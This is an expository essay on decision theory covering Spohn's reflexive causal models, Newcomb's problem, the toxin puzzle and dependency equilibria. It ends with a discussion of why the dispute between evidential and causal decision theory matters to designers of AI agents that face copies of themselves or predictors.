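On Spohn's graph, the agent ends up with the same numbers as an evidentialist. He uses three stories about smoking to show that his theory is different from EDT. With the earlier utilities of 1 for the pleasure of smoking and −10 for cancer, suppose in each story that 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers get cancer, and that half of all people smoke. Spohn's method then gives these values:

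| What links smoking and cancer | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer | −7 | −2 |
| A gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke | −4 | −5 |
| The desire to smoke causes cancer, but smoking does not | −7 | −2 |

Spohn recommends smoking only in the story about the gene, which has the same structure as Eells's graph. An evidentialist who didn't use the tickle defence would abstain in all three stories, because the statistics are the same. For Spohn, the evidence an act provides about something it doesn't cause is relevant only if the decision causes both.

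Spohn's advice about the harmful desire is harder to accept. If somebody has a craving and can't get rid of it, the harm is done, and they might as well enjoy smoking. Spohn says a rational person wouldn't have the desire. That is reasonable if "desire" means a decision to smoke, but people can't usually choose their cravings, and his decision variable includes both the decision and the craving. Combining them matters less in Newcomb's problem, where everybody wants the money and the predictor only needs to detect what they have decided.

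The method can also go wrong if the agent leaves a common cause out of its graph. Suppose an agent in the story about the gene leaves out the gene. Spohn's general rule then adds an arrow from the decision to cancer, because the decision comes first. The graph now looks just like the one for the harmful desire, and the agent will abstain for no good reason. So the agent must be sure that its decision influences the other effect and isn't merely correlated with it.

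### Committed all along

The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but the agent in Newcomb's problem may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so its decision seems to come too late. Spohn replies that the decision need not be late just because deliberation starts late. The agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and discover this by deliberating. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is "the only weak part".

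The comparison doesn't show enough, because believing that there are no polar bears in Africa only requires being ready to say so if asked. Commitment in Spohn's sense also requires ruling out reconsideration, and it is hard to see how someone could have done this for a problem they had never heard of.

Spohn also says that an agent is committed to one-boxing "simply by being rational". This assumes that rationality favours one-boxing. If an agent has always thought it rational to follow dominance, a good predictor will notice this and leave the opaque box empty. A predictor who examined Spohn in 1980 would presumably have expected him to take both boxes. If he had then changed his mind in front of the boxes and taken only the opaque one, he would have got nothing.

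On Spohn's own account, people who decide only when they are in front of the boxes should take both. But an agent may not know whether it was already committed. Suppose it has credence e that it decided early enough to influence the predictor, and it averages the results of the two graphs, weighted by this credence. One-boxing is better by 799,000 if the decision was early and worse by 1,000 if it was late, so if such averaging is legitimate, the agent should take one box when e is above 0.00125. Spohn doesn't propose such averaging, though it would resemble Kment's compromise between EDT and CDT.

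In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) offer Spohn a "friendly amendment". They treat a decision as a process that starts when the predictor interviews the player and ends when the player takes the boxes. The common cause is the first stage of this process, and the player may change her mind several times before the end. The stages form a single process because a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time.

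Viger and colleagues compare such a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the shot. But a golfer who plans to stop as soon as the club hits the ball will hit it badly, because the body can't perform the first half of the swing properly without the second. They think that a player who intends to take the extra thousand at the end will similarly reveal her intention at the interview. They agree that a friend who replaces her at the last minute should take both boxes, because the predictor never examined the friend.

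The analogy explains why planning to take both boxes is a mistake, but it is less helpful once the prediction has been made. If a golfer with a sore shoulder has already hit the ball well and finds that she can stop her swing, she has no reason to continue, and two-boxers think that the player in front of the boxes is in the same position. Viger and colleagues reply that if a successful one-boxer had taken both boxes, she would have had a different psychological history, and the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. This reply backtracks, inferring a different past from a different act, which causal decision theorists don't allow when they evaluate acts.

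### Keeping the decision closed

The toxin puzzle avoids the problem of unconscious commitment, but you still have to stick to your decision until noon. For Spohn, someone who is decided refuses to reconsider and doesn't even think that they might. He allows that a woman can honestly promise to marry a man and decide two weeks later not to. An observer can say that she decided twice, but if she had expected to decide again, her promise wouldn't have expressed a real decision. So a reflexive model contains only one decision for each act.

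By Spohn's definition, a decision stays closed from the agent's point of view. The question is whether you can make such a decision about the toxin. You know that when noon comes, drinking it will be as bad for you as losing $500 and will gain you nothing. If you expect to notice this and act on it, you haven't decided to drink in Spohn's sense, and an accurate scanner will find no intention to drink.

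Spohn points out that people often go to bed with a plan and simply carry it out the next morning, and that they choose holidays months in advance. But in most such cases they still have their original reasons when the time comes, whereas in the toxin puzzle the reason for drinking disappears at midnight. A computer program could meet Spohn's condition more easily than a person, for example by storing its choice at midnight and then, at noon, executing whatever it stored.

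A complete theory would also have to explain when an agent should fix its later acts now and when it should leave them open. Spohn sketches a procedure that begins with the last decision, where the agent maximizes conditional expected utility, and works backwards to the present. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. His version also lets an agent settle several acts at once, which brings it closer to resolute choice, where an agent sticks to its plan. But he writes of the correct general rule, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows."

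Spohn thinks that this gap doesn't affect his results, because his models of the two puzzles contain only one decision and one act. That is true once we have chosen the models, but in the toxin puzzle, the choice between a model with an early decision and one with a late decision already determines whether you should drink. A general rule would help only if it also specified when the agent may treat a decision as final.

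### Whether this is still causal decision theory

Spohn says he remains a causal decision theorist because all the arrows in his reflexive graphs are ordinary causal arrows. He adds that two-boxing can't define CDT, since Eells recommends two-boxing and counts as an evidentialist.

Causal decision theorists can accept part of Spohn's conclusion without accepting shadow arrows. If they approve of acquiring a disposition to one-box before the prediction, they can approve of deciding to one-box before it for the same reason.

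Standard causal decision theorists disagree with Spohn about what the agent should do once it is in front of the boxes. If it can choose again at that point, its early decision has already had its effect, so standard CDT recommends taking both. Causal reasoning supports Spohn's recommendation only if the early decision was the agent's last choice. Functional decision theory also treats the choice as something other than the physical act, namely the output of a decision procedure.

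Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also recommends one-boxing, but he argues for it differently and criticizes Spohn's account. One of his objections is that Spohn adds a hidden predisposition to Nozick's story, which turns deciding into discovering one's inclinations. He also questions how an agent using the basic model should interpret the shadow arrow. Poellinger thinks that an agent who explains the arrow by an earlier decision will need a further model of that decision, and so on without end, while an agent who treats the arrow as just a correlation is reasoning evidentially.

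Spohn can avoid the regress by saying that the reflexive model explains the arrow and needs no further model to explain it. The charge of evidential reasoning is more serious, because the agent's final calculation is the same as an evidentialist's. But unlike an evidentialist, Spohn requires a causal justification before the agent may use the probabilities in that calculation.

Poellinger's own model links the act directly to the prediction by what he calls an epistemic contour, an undirected connection that represents knowledge that two things always match. The prediction causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the agent's decision to the act but leaves the contour in place. Setting the act to "one box" therefore also sets the prediction to "one box", and the agent gets a million. Setting the act to "both boxes" gives the agent a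 thousand.

This model lets the agent change its mind as often as it likes, because the contour connects the prediction to the final act. It also avoids the early commitment that Spohn found awkward. But Poellinger's model assumes that the prediction would still match the act after an intervention, which two-boxers deny. He concedes that the model doesn't describe the physical causes, and defends it as an account of how we think about prediction. The contour is also deterministic, so it suits a perfect predictor better than one that is right 90% of the time.

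### How the predictor works

The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that CDT recommends different choices depending on how the predictor makes its forecast. His version of the problem includes these conditions:

- The predictor fills the boxes before the participant starts deliberating about them there.
- The participant has plenty of time and is free to reconsider any earlier opinion.
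- The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both.
- Nothing the participant knows, including how their deliberation is going, should change their credence that the prediction is right given their choice.

Neal objects to Spohn's account, arguing that people can reconsider a long-held view and reach a quite different conclusion, so a latent opinion about the boxes isn't yet a decision.

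A predictor could realistically work by sorting people into categories and recording how often the members of each take one box. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their diets, churches and reading, and perhaps also in how they approach Newcomb's problem. A predictor might achieve 80% accuracy using library or church records. Under EDT, one-boxing would then have an expected value of 800,000 and two-boxing 201,000. Neal recommends taking both boxes, because the participant's choice has no effect on the records.

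This kind of prediction fits Eells's graph, because the predictor relies on factors that influence people's decisions and never observes the participant's own decision. Spohn's theory should therefore also recommend two-boxing. Neal makes a related criticism of a game show that Viger and colleagues describe. The predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Her classmates openly scoff at one-boxing, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is probably empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so she should take both.

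Neal uses an "impersonal" version of the problem to strengthen the case for two-boxing. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most people in the population would do. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box, and initially think these equally likely. If a participant who considers themselves typical takes one box, their credence that most people would do the same is

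(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

So EDT still recommends taking one box. But either everyone's opaque box contains the million or nobody's does, and in both cases the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so the argument from the one-boxers' wealth fails here. An evidentialist can reply that people who take one box still have reason to expect more money. Neal agrees that they should expect more, but doesn't think this is a reason to take one box.

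Neal thinks that a predictor could predict people almost perfectly only by simulating their thoughts in detail. On his view of consciousness, such a simulation would be conscious, and a participant couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real person's box, and if they are the real person, it costs them $1,000. If they think both are equally likely and care only about how much the real person gets, one-boxing has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected cost of $500, so CDT recommends it.

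This argument doesn't need Spohn's early commitment, because the simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the box. It depends on the participant's uncertainty about whether they are the real person or a simulation. If a simulation couldn't be conscious, a conscious participant would know that they were the real person, and Neal would recommend taking both boxes. If the predictor ran several unreliable simulations, he thinks it might be best to choose at random.

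Neal doubts that anyone could ever simulate a human being accurately enough for near-perfect prediction. An AI running on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict, because the predictor could copy it and run the copy first in the same artificial environment. Neal thinks the right choice for the AI may differ from the right choice for a human, depending on whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

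## Spohn's dependency equilibria

Only one agent chooses in Newcomb's problem, while the other predicts, but both players choose in the prisoner's dilemma, and each player's act may be evidence about the other's. Nash equilibria exclude such evidence because they treat the players' acts as independent. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, proposed an alternative that allows for it. He wanted to show that two rational players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

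### The definition

Call the players Ann and Bob. A joint distribution p assigns a probability to every combination of their acts. From it we can calculate p(b | a), the probability that Bob does b given that Ann does a. Let u(a, b) be Ann's utility if they do a and b. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act a that Ann performs with positive probability satisfies

Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

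for every alternative a′, where the sums run over Bob's acts, and if the same holds for Bob with the roles reversed. Each player thus maximizes utility conditional on their own act, as EDT recommends. If Ann might perform either of two acts, both must be equally good by this measure.

The distribution includes probabilities for Ann's own acts, which Spohn's 1977 principle excludes from her decision model. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) interprets these probabilities as other people's beliefs about her. To choose, Ann needs only the probabilities of Bob's acts conditional on hers.

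Here is a dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator):

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Ann defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Bob cooperates with probability 0.75 given that Ann does, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to her. He cooperates with probability 0.25 given that she defects, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The acts tie because 0.75 is the threshold above which cooperating is worth more.

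This is one of a family of equilibria that Spohn found. Let t be each player's probability of cooperating. If, given that one player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability (1 + t)/2, and given that the first defects, the other cooperates with probability t/2, then both acts are worth 1 + t to the first player. As t rises from 0 to 1, the equilibria run from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

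### Acts that nobody performs

The definition can't be applied at the two ends of this family. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that Ann defects is zero, so the probability of Bob's act given that she defects is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But we need that probability to tell whether cooperating is best for her.

Spohn's solution is to approach the certain case through distributions that give every combination some positive probability. A distribution counts as a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of these converges to it and, in the limit, every act that has positive probability there is at least as good as every alternative. The table gives one sequence for each end of the family, with ε taking the values 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on:

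| | Towards mutual cooperation | Towards mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| Only Ann cooperates | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| Only Bob cooperates | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| Both defect | ε | (1 − ε)² |
| Value of cooperating in the limit | 2 | 0 |
| Value of defecting in the limit | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, a player who defected would be nearly certain that the other had too, because ε is much larger than ε². When ε is 0.01, cooperating is worth almost 2 and defecting about 1.02. In the right-hand column, the acts are independent, so a player who cooperated would still expect the other to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both dependency equilibria.

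Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium as long as each player's probability of cooperating, given that the other defects, is at most one half, so it doesn't need such a strong correlation.

The same method works in other games. Spohn proves that if a combination of acts is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium. To construct the sequence, we put nearly all the probability on the good combination and the rest on the Nash equilibrium. Departing from the good combination is then a sign that everyone has fallen back on the Nash equilibrium, where nobody does better. In a later manuscript, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus extend the result to any number of players and to combinations that are at least as good as some other dependency equilibrium. They also show that in a dependency equilibrium, no player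 can expect less than they could guarantee by their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma this guaranteed amount is 1, so it can't be an equilibrium for Ann to cooperate for certain while Bob defects.

### Correlated equilibria

The game theorist Robert Aumann had already allowed for correlated acts in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, we can imagine that a mediator draws a combination of acts from a distribution that all the players know and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the recommendation. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (Connelly, Galgano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who want to go to a concert together. The first gets 3 if they both hear Bach and 2 if they both hear Stravinsky. These payoffs are reversed for the second, and both get nothing if they go to different concerts.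 They can toss a coin and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Whichever way it lands, neither would gain by going to the other concert alone.

In symbols, the condition for a correlated equilibrium is

Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) × u(a′, b).

The condition for a correlated equilibrium differs from Spohn's only in having p(b | a) instead of p(b | a′) on the right-hand side. When Ann considers departing from a recommendation, she keeps the beliefs about Bob that she formed on receiving it. If the mediator always recommends that both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, Ann expects Bob to cooperate and can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of that game.

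Conversely, the coin toss is not a dependency equilibrium. Given that the first person goes to Bach, the other does too, and the outcome is worth 3 to the first person. Given that the first person goes to Stravinsky, it is worth only 2, so someone who maximizes conditional utility would never go there. Spohn and colleagues explain that the two concepts suit different sources of correlation. Once people have seen the coin, they learn nothing more about each other's choices from their own, whereas in a dependency equilibrium each person's act remains evidence of what the other will do.

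### Spohn's causal story

Spohn thought of dependency equilibria about two decades before he published the idea, but put it aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense". Bob's act could depend on Ann's if he saw her act first, but then her act couldn't also depend on his without a causal loop.

One way around this is to argue that two players in the same situation will act alike, so both should cooperate. Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument too quick. Players who both defect also act alike, and the argument doesn't apply to games where the players' situations differ.

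Spohn's own answer is that the acts can have a common cause, because the players' decisions may have a shared history. In the original story, the players are criminals held in separate cells. Spohn and colleagues point out that the two have committed many crimes together and had plenty of opportunity to form linked expectations, which they needn't give up when the police separate them.

Whether this supports cooperation depends on what happened in that shared history. Suppose Ann decided to stay silent while she and Bob were still together, and Bob noticed and did the same. Her decision then influenced both acts, so Spohn's reflexive decision models support cooperation, as they support drinking in the toxin puzzle. But suppose instead that a similar upbringing made them either both loyal or both disloyal, and that each decides alone in the cell. Their acts are still correlated, but their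 upbringing is now the common cause, like the gene in Spohn's smoking example, where he recommends smoking. By the same reasoning, Ann should defect. The joint distribution could be identical in both cases, so Ann can't determine from it which kind of history she has.

Spohn says that the players are free to break the link between them, in which case they defect. Two-boxers will say that Ann should break it once she is in her cell, so Spohn's argument again depends on her not reconsidering her earlier decision. An evidentialist can accept dependency equilibria without a causal explanation of the correlation, provided that the correlation is real.

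### What mathematicians have found

When two players have two acts each, a joint distribution consists of four probabilities that add up to 1. We can picture it as a point in a tetrahedron whose corners are the four combinations of acts. If each player might perform either act, each player's two acts must be equally good, which gives one equation per player. The tetrahedron is three-dimensional, so the solutions to these two equations usually form a curve. Irem Portakal and Bernd Sturmfels began the study of these solution sets in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) and named them Spohn varieties.

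Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory*, explain that for most two-by-two games the curve is elliptic, a smooth type of curve also important in number theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the curve splits into two simpler ones. One is the family that runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the other contains lopsided equilibria. At one end of the second curve, three outcomes have probability 1/3 each: both cooperate, both defect, or Bob cooperates alone. Ann then expects a payoff of 2 whichever act she performs, and Bob expects 1. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that every prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than mutual defection.

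Which Nash equilibria count as dependency equilibria depends on how the definition treats acts with probability zero. Under Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium of a two-by-two game is a dependency equilibrium. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, first consider a stricter rule that requires all of a player's acts, even those the player never performs, to be equally good in the limit. This rule excludes the Nash equilibrium in which both people in the concert example go to Bach. The first person gets 3 there and could never expect more than 2 from going to Stravinsky, so the two acts can't be equally good.

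To include such cases, Portakal and Windisch allow the approximating "probabilities" to be negative or complex numbers. All Nash equilibria then count as dependency equilibria in typical games, though not in every game. But their definition also admits the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma where Ann cooperates for certain and Bob defects, which leaves her with less than she could have guaranteed herself. Negative probabilities don't describe anyone's beliefs, so Spohn's definition seems better for decision theory, even if theirs is easier to study with algebra.

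Games with more than two players also allow kinds of equilibria between Nash and dependency equilibria. In *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games*, Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz (2025) represent the players as points and draw a line between two players if their acts may depend on each other directly. Players with no path of lines between them act independently. The resulting equilibria are Nash equilibria if there are no lines, and dependency equilibria if there is a line between every two players.

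In a typical game with three players and two acts each, the Nash equilibria are isolated points, while the equations for dependency equilibria have a four-dimensional set of solutions. If only two of the players are linked, the solutions form a curve. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which some equilibria on this curve are better for all three players than the Nash equilibrium. Linking only some players would suit a group in which only some members have a shared past, although someone still has to decide which players to treat as linked.

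### Agents who never interact

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) applies dependency equilibria to agents who have never had contact. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilizations too far apart to influence one another, and some of their members may reason much as humans do but value different things. If a human decides to take the others' values into account, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing so too.

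In a simple version of Treutlein's model, two distant agents have one unit of resources each, and spending x on a goal in one place achieves √x. Each agent cares about its own goal in both places. If each spends everything on its own goal, each gets 1. If each divides its resources equally between the two goals, both do better, getting √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. But whatever the other does, each agent would get more by spending everything on its own goal, so they face a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

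The benefit depends heavily on how common the other goal is. Suppose there are many agents, and each thinks that half of the others share its goal and half have the other goal. The best even-handed compromise is again to divide resources equally, and everyone gains 41%. If each agent thinks that only a tenth of the others have the other goal, the best compromise is to spend about 1% of resources on that goal, and the gain falls to about 0.6%. The gain is smaller because agents expect to meet fewer others who can help them, and those they do meet give less.

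Treutlein extends Spohn's dependency equilibria to games in which players are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances, and to choices that vary continuously, such as how much to spend. He proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium of such a game is a dependency equilibrium. One such outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. He suggests that distant agents, who can't negotiate, might settle on this solution because it stands out as one that others would also think of.

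Treutlein counts Spohn's version of CDT among the theories that tell agents to use this kind of evidence. However, Spohn's causal explanation relies on the criminals being able to influence each other before the police arrived, and human decisions can't influence a distant civilization. EDT can recommend cooperation without such influence, if human choices are evidence about that civilization's choices. *Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners' dilemma*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, likewise models cooperation that results from players' belief that they are similar, without requiring them to predict each other.

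### Too many equilibria

A theory that permits both cooperation and defection gives Ann little help in choosing between them. Some dependency equilibria are also plainly bad. In Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. If each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do, both acts are worth 0, and this is a dependency equilibrium, even though both players would do better by choosing the same act.

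Spohn and colleagues consider requiring players to choose an equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. This rule selects mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and "high" in Hi-Lo. It doesn't help the two concert-goers, who prefer different equilibria. It also doesn't help when one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Every division can be a dependency equilibrium if the proposer believes that asking for more would make refusal likely enough. Spohn and colleagues leave the choice among equilibria open, and admit that the problem looks even more pressing than it does for Nash equilibria. The same problem arises for Treutlein's distant agents, since some of them might do better by forming a smaller group with its own compromise.

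The beliefs that select one equilibrium over another also need explaining. Spohn and colleagues show that if players know each other's beliefs and know that everyone maximizes conditional utility, their beliefs form a dependency equilibrium, but this doesn't explain how the players came to have those beliefs. Spohn and colleagues also adapt Skyrms's model of deliberation, and argue that if the players' beliefs settle, they form a dependency equilibrium. But deliberation may never settle, and some ways of adjusting beliefs gradually destroy the correlation between the players' acts, because they change the probabilities of each player's acts separately.

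Experience is a more promising source. Spohn and colleagues suggest that players could record how often each combination of acts has occurred, instead of recording each player's acts separately. Researchers extended the concept to learning agents in 2025. From such a record, Ann could learn that Bob usually cooperates when she does. But if both always cooperate, the record contains no cases of defection, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only because of what each player believes their own defection would indicate about the other's act. Ann could defect occasionally to find out what Bob does when she defects, but he might learn to expect it.

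## Why the dispute might matter to designers of AI agents

Neither Spohn nor Joyce developed his theory for AI agents. Others, mostly computer scientists and members of the rationalist community, drew the connection. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) argues that anyone who builds very capable AI systems needs to understand what makes a decision good, because tests can't cover every situation the systems will meet. It cites Joyce as a representative of CDT and credits Spohn and Yudkowsky with independently discovering that an agent should ask what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. This isn't quite Spohn's view, since the decision in his models is an ordinary event that causes other events.

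The argument that designers should care about the dispute goes roughly like this:

1. AI agents will often face copies of themselves, or others who can predict them from their weights, code or past behaviour.
2. In such situations, EDT, CDT and their rivals recommend different acts.
3. The difference can be large, in money, cooperation or safety.
4. Designers can influence which theory an agent follows.
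5. So designers have reason to care which theory their agents follow.

A designer can accept this without believing that any of the theories is the true account of rationality.

### Copies and predictors

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their behaviour. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that AI systems differ because others can duplicate or inspect their source code or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Soares and Fallenstein write that an agent could face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who might predict its choice with 90% accuracy because they know how it works.

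Exact copies may still be uncommon. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that interacting agents already often run on the same family of language models. But two agents are exact copies only if they have the same base model, rounding of its weights, surrounding software and instructions. Two assistants that bargain for different people have different instructions, so one can't be certain that the other will make the same choice.

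The argument can also apply to agents that are similar but not identical. Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for such agents. An agent considering a change of strategy supposes that the other will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise carry on as before. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and suppose both players are defecting and getting 1 each. Switching to cooperation yields 2 if the other switches too and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 2b. This is more than 1 when b is above one half, so mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium. EDT needed a credence of 0.75 in the earlier calculation because a defector there gave some probability to the other cooperating, whereas here an agent that keeps defecting expects the other to keep defecting too.

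Predictors don't need to be very accurate, and people are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020, after some 2.2 million reported rounds, it had won 61% more rounds than it had lost.

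### Where the theories disagree

EDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy and CDT recommends defecting, but the two theories don't always disagree when someone can predict the agent. Neal argued that if the predictor works by simulating the agent, CDT recommends one-boxing too, because the agent might be the simulation. This holds only if the agent would still care, as a simulation, how much money the real agent gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a person not to care. A designer could make sure a program cares by giving it the goal of making its owner rich, which is the same goal whether or not the program is a simulation. For agents that others predict by running them, the choice of goal may matter as much as the choice of decision theory.

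Nor does the disagreement always favour EDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI agent that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this rule. Once the agent has received it, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The expected losses, before the researcher finds anything out, are very different:

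| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | $0 | $150 million | $0.6 million |

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

In Newcomb's problem, even a two-boxer leaves with a thousand dollars. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which an agent that follows CDT pays to take part and loses money.

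A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing money, so the expected value of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Buying neither box costs nothing, so an agent that follows EDT declines.

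CDT uses the buyer's credences about the boxes without conditioning them on the purchase. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀, which add up to 1, be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted it would buy the first box, the second box or neither.

- The credence that the first box contains money is p₀ + p₂.
- The credence that the second box contains money is p₀ + p₁.

These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50, so CDT recommends buying it. Once the buyer has paid, it will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

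A less accurate seller can do the same with a smaller prize. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values at least one box at 12.5 cents more than its price, but loses 10 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the offer into a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer, following CDT, then treats its Tuesday choice like any other event, so it expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents. It therefore pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

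A causal decision theorist might reply that agents often prefer different things at different times. In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both boxes afterwards. But in that case the agent loses its influence over the contents of the box between the two times. Here the seller has made her prediction before Monday, and the only relevant change between Monday and Tuesday is which choice the buyer is making.

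Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the seller makes a profit, so people would have a motive to make such offers if agents that followed CDT were common.

### How causal decision theorists can answer

One objection is that the seller couldn't predict an agent that follows CDT. If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, it would find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But standard CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and only permits it when the boxes look equally good. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she saw the buyer toss a coin, which would give the buyer a causal reason not to. And if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be unsatisfactory to conclude that such a program can't follow CDT.

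Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, answers that the buyer should choose by the credences it has at the time of choice, not by those it had before deliberating. If it has decided to buy one box, it thinks that box is probably empty and would rather have the other. If it has decided to buy neither, it thinks both are probably full and would rather buy one. So it should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an evidentialist. If she can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz suggests that declining may then be the better option, or that there may be no rational recommendation.

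This is close to Joyce's account of deliberation. When the buyer is equally inclined towards each box, both look at least 50 cents better than declining, so Joyce would presumably let it pick either. A program that always broke the tie the same way would lose a dollar every time to a seller who had read its code.

Aversion to risk might also lead the buyer to decline. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar case with a safe envelope containing $40 and two boxes containing $100 between them. If the predictor expects the agent to take one of the boxes, the $100 is in the other. Ordinary CDT never recommends the envelope, because one of the boxes always looks worth at least $50, and Joyce's kind of deliberation doesn't change this. Solomon shows that CDT can recommend the envelope if it gives less weight to the chance of doing better than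 the worst outcome, for example by squaring that chance.

This rule makes buying one of the seller's boxes worth −1 + 3 × 0.5² = −0.25 when the buyer thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, so the buyer declines. But a buyer that expects to decline has reason to think the boxes are full. If its credence that a box is full rises to 0.8, buying that box is worth −1 + 3 × 0.8² = 0.92, and the buyer again has reason to buy. Solomon acknowledges the same limit in the envelope case, where risk-averse CDT permits an agent to take the envelope but doesn't always require it.

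Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair. The buyer could consider several sets of credences, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. It would then buy neither box, but it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 on every set of credences.

They are less hopeful about having the buyer follow the plan it would have committed to at its first decision. This rule saves the 20 cents on Monday, but it makes no difference if the seller offers the boxes only once. It also lets an irrelevant earlier decision change what the agent should do later. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Under the rule, it should take one box, because on Thursday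 it would have committed to doing so. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, and under the rule it should take both boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer list Spohn's theory among those that recommend declining the seller's offer. That classification is right if the seller detected the buyer's decision itself. If she only observed things that influence the decision, Spohn's method gives the same answer as standard CDT, and the buyer loses money.

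### Judging a theory by how agents fare

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that defends two-boxing, admits that one-boxers usually end up much richer but still calls them irrational. This answers the "why ain'cha rich?" argument if the question is what a person in front of the boxes should do. But a designer chooses what kind of agent will face the boxes. If the designer wants the agent to make money, and the predictor will examine the agent's code, the designer should build a one-boxer, and CDT recommends this too.

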